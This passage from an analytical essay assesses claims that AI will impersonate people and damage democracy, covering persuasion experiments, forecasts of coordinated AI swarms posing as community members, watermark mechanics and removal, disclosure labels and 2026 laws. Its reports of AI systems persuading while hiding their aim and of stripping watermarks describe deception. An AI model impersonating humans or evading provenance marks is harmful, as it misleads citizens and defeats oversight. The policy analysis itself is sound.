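In these experiments people knew, or were warned, that they might be dealing with software. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Compared with a neutral chat, it also increased donations to Save the Children by over three times as much as the canvassers did.

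The AI's advantage came from speed. It answered within a second, in nearly 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead disappeared, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then. People rated the slower AI as more humanlike even though it persuaded less, which suggests that the AI's advantage didn't come from passing for human. Only a comparison between people who knew they were talking to an AI and people who didn't could settle that.

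These experiments support Harari's premise in an odd way. AI can out-argue the best human persuaders in writing, without friendship and perhaps without disguise. Harari describes a mastery of human weakness, but in these experiments the AI's advantage looks more like an ability to outproduce people within a single conversation. Participants did show a weakness, however, in that their sense that their partner had lied bore almost no relation to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

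The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues went back to participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the chats, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up. This matters because Harari is worried about companions that people talk to daily, and nobody in these studies had a relationship with the AI. There is now good evidence for his claim that AI can persuade people, but his claim about intimacy is still a guess.

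### Democracy as a conversation

In *Nexus*, Harari argues that a working democracy needs both a free public conversation on key issues and a minimum of social order and trust in institutions. He says bots threaten the first by crowding into the debate and the second by making people doubt whoever they meet there. He had earlier written in The Economist that if he can't tell whether he is conversing with a human or an AI, "that's the end of democracy".

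This claim is too strong, because voters also learn about politics from people they know, and courts, parties and elections don't stop working when an online forum fills with bots. A more defensible claim would be that democracies lose something important when people can't tell how many of their fellow citizens hold a view.

Harari's best evidence that technology can wreck the public conversation comes from social media, which he calls humanity's first contact with AI. In San Francisco he argued that since Americans, Israelis, French people and Brazilians have all become unable to talk to each other, the cause can't be the conditions of any one country and must be "the underlying technology". This inference is weak, because those countries were also exposed to the same financial crisis and the same pandemic. His book *Nexus* is more careful. According to SuperSummary, it grants that algorithms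 may contribute to polarisation but concedes that the exact causes are hard to pin down. He made the San Francisco remarks within a month of publishing that concession, and two years later in London he again contrasted our sophisticated information technology with the fact that "we can no longer agree". His argument is better judged by the book's more careful version, which leaves digital anarchy as a possibility to guard against.

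Harari's critics have mostly raised other objections. Robinson broadly accepts the warning about trust but thinks the book overlooks a future in which people merge with their machines. That may happen, but it wouldn't help a democracy with an election next year. The economist Pierre Lemieux, writing on Econlib in May 2023, feared Harari's remedy more than the problem, because a state that controls AI can use it against disobedient citizens. This is a serious objection to some forms of regulation, but it doesn't challenge Harari's account of the danger.

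The strongest objection to the diagnosis came from one of Lemieux's readers, who pointed out that political content has never been in short supply. Millions of people produce it daily for free, but attention is scarce, and the reader doubted that anyone would read the bots. Lemieux answered that a hundred million bots repeating a claim could make it seem credible by making it familiar. Another reader described the scammers who text a "wrong number" and spend weeks building trust with whoever replies. Chatbots could do that work at almost no cost. Both answers are plausible, but scarce attention is still a reason why success in a paid experiment may not carry over to politics, since few people outside a survey will sit through a fourteen-minute argument about policy with a stranger.

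### What has happened in elections

In April 2023 Harari asked readers to imagine the 2024 American presidential race with AI tools mass-producing political content and fake news. People were using such tools by the time of the race, but the best-known review of the results is reassuring. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2024) examined WIRED magazine's collection of AI uses in elections around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and argued that most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay (2025) reached a similar view in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, partly because persuading large numbers of voters is hard by any means.

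So the 2024 warning, if Harari meant it as a forecast, was wrong or at least early. But these reviews are mainly evidence about deception and flooding. A collection of known deepfakes can't include a private conversation that changed someone's vote, or a bot that nobody caught. The users of r/changemyview argued with bots for months without noticing.

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in Science, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) describe a danger that such counts would easily miss. Large groups of AI-run accounts, each with a lasting identity and a memory, could coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. A swarm could make a fringe opinion look like the view of a whole community without winning any argument, and people are often influenced by what they think others believe. This combines deceiving people with outproducing them, and it comes closer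 to Harari's digital anarchy than anything in the persuasion experiments. The article is a forecast of how such an operation could work, and doesn't show that one has swung an election.

Harari also predicted that by 2028 humans might no longer run the American presidential race. That date hasn't arrived, but part of the prediction is already happening. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters. People still decide which voters to contact and what the AI should argue for. Harari may well turn out to be right if "run" means writing the messages and answering the replies, but nothing in the evidence so far suggests that AI will decide what a campaign is for.

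## The laws they proposed, the objections, and what has been enacted

People still decide which voters a campaign's bots contact and what the bots argue for, so the law can hold someone responsible. Dennett focused mainly on the companies that build the models, while Harari focused on the people who run fake accounts and the platforms that host them.

### What the two men asked for

In The Atlantic, Dennett proposed making it a crime to create a counterfeit person and a crime to engage in "passing along" one. The law already treats forged money this way, punishing both the forger and anyone who knowingly spends the notes. Under his proposal, AI output would carry a watermark that software can recognise, and the makers of phones, computers and televisions would install software that interrupts a fake message with a warning. Daily Nous quotes him calling for "horrific penalties" for anyone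 who disables watermarks.

Dennett also wanted AI companies to be strictly liable for any misuse of their products, so a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence or intent. Executives and their technicians would risk life in prison and billions in restitution. He told the journalist Tom Chatfield that a ban "won't be perfect" but "will help" (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026).

Liability for any misuse goes well beyond the law on forged money, which doesn't make a printer manufacturer pay whenever a customer prints banknotes. It would also be hard to apply to Dennett's main worry. A widow cheated by a fake suitor can show what she lost, but if a fake resident sways a council's vote on a road, it's unclear who could sue or for how much.

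In 2023 Harari first proposed requiring AI to disclose that it is AI. In Geneva that July he also proposed 20 years in jail for anyone who fakes people, or who runs a platform and doesn't take effective measures against fakes. He expected that tech giants facing such sentences would quickly "find ways to prevent the platforms from being overflown with fake people", as Mollman reports. He has also suggested that people sign up for social media accounts in person. In *Nexus* he adds that a human institution should vet the principles by which algorithms amplify or silence voices in public debate. Harari answers the objection that these proposals violate free speech by saying that free speech is a right for humans and not for bots.

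Others had already proposed or enacted much of this. In 2015 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law requiring AI systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. He called it a "red flag" law, after the 1865 British rule that a person carrying a red flag had to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle. California's law against deceptive bots took effect in July 2019, and the legal scholar Frank Pasquale wrote in *New Laws of Robotics* (2020) that AI should not "counterfeit humanity". Dennett and Harari mostly added heavier penalties, and Dennett also added the detectors in people's devices.

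### What a label changes

A disclosure rule deals directly with impersonation. If the bot posting as "Margaret from Mill Lane" has to identify itself as a bot, a neighbour won't spend an evening trying to change its mind, and nobody will count it among the residents who object to the road. But the widower in the same town already knows that his companion app is software, so he wouldn't learn anything from a label.

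In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether a label makes a message less persuasive. They had GPT-4o write messages supporting four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed one to each of 1,601 Americans. Some participants were told that an expert AI had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by 0.11 points, and it was about a point smaller than the increase with the human label. Both differences could be due to chance. Participants mostly believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result.

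The messages were reasoned arguments on subjects where few people had firm views, so ignoring the label wasn't necessarily foolish. No participants read personal testimony like Margaret's, where a label ought to matter more.

A study of chatbot conversations found a similar result. In July 2026, for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot moved opinion by 12.6 points without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label in the European Union's design. The effect fell to 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

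The obvious explanation for the plain label's weak result is that 98 to 99 per cent of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, knew they had talked to an AI. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond when a label reveals that an apparent human is an AI. It does show that people can change their minds even when they know they are talking to an AI, and that knowing its purpose helps them resist. That supports requiring persuasive bots to disclose who sent them and why, a rule neither Dennett nor Harari put at the centre of his case. The EU already requires political advertisers to name their sponsors. A dishonest campaign could misstate its purpose, so someone would have to check what it disclosed.

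Labels also have drawbacks. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) cites experiments in which people judged headlines labelled as AI-generated to be less accurate even when they were true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises research that found that when only some items carry a warning, people find the unlabelled ones more credible. If AI labels have the same effect, a disclosure rule that only honest people obey could make an undisclosed Margaret more believable.

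### Why a banknote is easier to protect than a paragraph

To deal with dishonest operators, Dennett proposed building the disclosure into the output. He modelled this on the EURion constellation, a pattern of five small rings that many central banks print repeatedly on their notes. When someone tries to copy a note, the colour photocopier's software searches the scan for rings of the right size and spacing, and blocks the copy if it finds them.

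A text watermark hides a pattern in the choice of words. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, then picks one at random. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence about cold weather could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Normally a random number determines the pick. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can check for it.

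The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a simple version in 2022. For each candidate word, the software uses the key and the preceding words to compute a number r between 0 and 1. It then picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p), where p is the probability the model gave that word. Each word still comes up with the probability the model gave it, but the chosen words tend to have a high r. The detector recomputes r for every word and adds up −ln(1 − r). Human text scores 1 per word on average, while words chosen from two equally likely candidates score 1.5. A hundred such choices would total about 150 instead of 100, and chance typically shifts the total by about 10. Ten choices would total about 15 instead of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. So the method needs a fairly long text with many points where more than one word was likely. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses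 a Google DeepMind method from the same family.

EURion works because the forger copies a genuine note, on which the central bank has already printed the rings. A counterfeit person isn't copied from anything genuine, so under Dennett's scheme the fake itself must carry the mark, which requires the cooperation of whoever supplies the tool used to make it.

A bot's operator can avoid the watermark in several ways. Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes it, though light editing probably won't, and a second model without a watermark can do the rewriting in seconds. People who download a model's weights and run it themselves can leave out the watermarking step. CREATe, a British research centre, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has released a tool that he says strips the watermark from Claude's text. Short posts can say a lot, and they may go unmarked even if the operator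 doesn't try to avoid the watermark. The EU's code on marking AI content sets a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking harms the quality of shorter texts, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*.

AI text also has no single issuer like a central bank. Each company has its own key, so a phone of the kind Dennett proposed would have to check a message against all of them, and if phones stored the keys, people could extract them and use them to forge or remove marks. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company currently offers its text detector only to selected organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, so Margaret's neighbours couldn't use it.

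Even a perfect detector would flag some real people as fake. If a resident writes her objection in Polish and has Claude translate it, the English letter carries a watermark because Claude chose every English word, and a phone that checked for watermarks would flash a warning. Watermarks help trace AI output that people make no effort to hide, which probably includes a lot of spam, but they don't show whether a person means what the text says.

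Images are easier to mark. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that OpenAI now puts Google's SynthID watermark in its images, and that Google designed the mark to persist through screenshots and resizing.

### Free speech and people mistaken for bots

Harari is probably right that a bot has no free speech of its own, but American courts also protect the people who want to hear it. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans request foreign communist mail in writing before the post office would deliver it. The justices relied on the rights of the recipients rather than the senders. By the same reasoning, a resident could claim a right to read a bot's case against the road. This is a good argument against banning bots from public debate, but a much weaker one against labelling them, because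 the resident's right to read the case hardly includes a right to be deceived about its source.

Judges are still working out how free speech protections apply to chatbots. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Labeling requirements can also be too burdensome. In October 2024, a federal judge in California blocked most of a state law on election deepfakes, partly because the required label would have filled the whole screen of a parody video.

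Harari's proposal for vetting algorithms faces a different obstacle, the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as protected expression. It did not decide whether that protection covers algorithms that respond only to what users do, the kind Harari blames for spreading outrage.

Harari should worry most about the objection Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo raised in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019). They argued that enforcing a disclosure rule requires somebody to decide which accounts are bots, and that a person wrongly accused may have to reveal their identity to prove they are human. Suppose a council employee opposes the road under a false name because she fears for her job. The builder could report her as a bot and wait for her to identify herself. Unmasking her would damage the town's debate more than leaving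 a few bots undetected.

### Proof of personhood

Signing up in person, as Harari suggests, would make fake accounts harder to create, but it would also leave a record of who is behind each account. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues tried to avoid creating such a record in *Personhood credentials* (2024). In their scheme, a person proves once to an issuer, such as a government office, that she is a real person and doesn't already have a credential. Her phone stores it. When she joins a forum, the phone proves mathematically that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one, and creates a pseudonym that works only there. The forum can stop her from opening fifty accounts, but neither the forum nor the issuer can link the pseudonym to her, even if they compare records.

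The credential scheme is closer to how money works than Dennett's watermark is, because it certifies what is genuine instead of relying on forgers to mark their fakes. Its main weakness is that people can lend or sell their credentials. A credential shows only that a human is behind the account, so a campaign might rent the accounts of two hundred residents and let AI write all their posts. But it couldn't invent 40,000 residents, so the scheme is better at preventing flooding than impersonation. It also gives power to whoever issues the credentials, and could shut out people who can't get one.

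Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, a company that uses iris scans for a similar purpose. Elon Musk favoured paid verification on Twitter, now X, and called limiting recommendations to verified accounts the only realistic defence against swarms of bots, according to Mollman. Poor verification can be worse than none, because it makes fake accounts look genuine. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue "verified" tick without X properly checking who they were.

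### What the law requires in December 2026

**The European Union** has gone furthest among democracies. Article 50 of its AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies must design AI systems that interact directly with people to let them know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. AI-generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. Fines run up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, and national authorities handle most enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The rules are only four months old, and no fines under them appear to have been made public.

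A voluntary code explains how to comply with the marking rules. The European Commission listed 266 signatories as of 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list does not include Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot, three Chinese companies whose models anyone can download, though the law applies to them too if they offer their systems in the EU.

The EU has adopted Harari's disclosure rule and part of Dennett's watermark, but not prison sentences or warnings on people's devices. Someone could still run Margaret without disclosing that she is an AI. The duty to inform people doesn't apply if a person copies the AI's words into the forum by hand. A professional lobbyist who published her posts would normally have to label them as AI-generated because they concern a matter of public interest, but the European Commission's *Article 50* exempts text that a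 human has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. A resident who runs her as a hobby has no duty to label anything, because the Act excludes personal use.

The AI Act separately prohibits some harmful manipulation, whether or not people know they are dealing with AI. The EU's nearest equivalent to Dennett's strict liability is its new product liability directive, which covers software. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but not for damage to democracy. They must show that the product was defective, but they don't have to prove negligence.

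**California** has several narrower laws. Its 2019 bot law prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its being artificial in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election (CalMatters, *AB 410*, 2025). A bot that discloses that it is a bot doesn't break this law, and neither would Margaret, as long as the council decides about the road without a public vote. A bill to broaden the law would have let public prosecutors seek $1,000 per violation, according to the California Legislature, but it stalled in committee in August 2025. The original law has no penalty of its own, and there is no well-known case of the state using it.

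Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable user might think otherwise, and users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. In September 2026 the state added stronger protections for children, which *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes. It also added a disclosure rule for customer service chatbots that starts in 2027. These laws address some of the attachments to chatbots that Harari worries about, but mostly as consumer protection.

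California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires AI developers to put hidden marks in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't require marks in text, where AI passes for human most easily. In September 2026 legislators extended the act to developers with fewer than a million users, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). Dennett wanted device makers to expose fakes. The act will instead require manufacturers of cameras and other recording devices to give users a way to mark genuine recordings, but only on devices first produced for sale in California from 2028.

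**China** has required both visible and hidden labels in AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels and mark posts as AI-made or suspected AI-made. The rules also forbid removing labels or supplying tools to remove them, a ban very close to what Dennett wanted. They set no fines of their own and leave punishment to other laws. In February 2026 China's internet regulator reported action against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content.

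China also requires people to register social media accounts under their real names and companies to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the state. Together, its laws come closer to Harari's list than those of any democracy. That should make democracies cautious about copying the list, because a state that can trace every account to a person can use those records to find its critics. Personhood credentials would avoid some of this danger, but no major jurisdiction requires platforms to use them.

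### Whether an AI can be a legal person

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Harari asked leaders the broader question of whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, able to own property, sue in court and enjoy freedom of speech. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026) has the transcript. He pointed out that companies are already legal persons in many countries, as are some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. He argued that their personhood had been a fiction until now because humans made the decisions for them, whereas an AI could soon run a bank account or a corporation by itself. He added that bots had been operating as "functional persons" on social media for at least a decade, and that anyone who objected should have acted then.

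Harari's question about legal personhood for AIs bears on his own rule that only humans should have free speech, since a state that made AIs legal persons might give them that right too. It wouldn't have to, because legal personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and a state could let an AI hold property without letting it speak in elections. Even if a state refused AIs personhood, the company that owns a chatbot is already a legal person and could defend the chatbot's output in court, as Character Technologies did. Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, and Utah did so in 2024.
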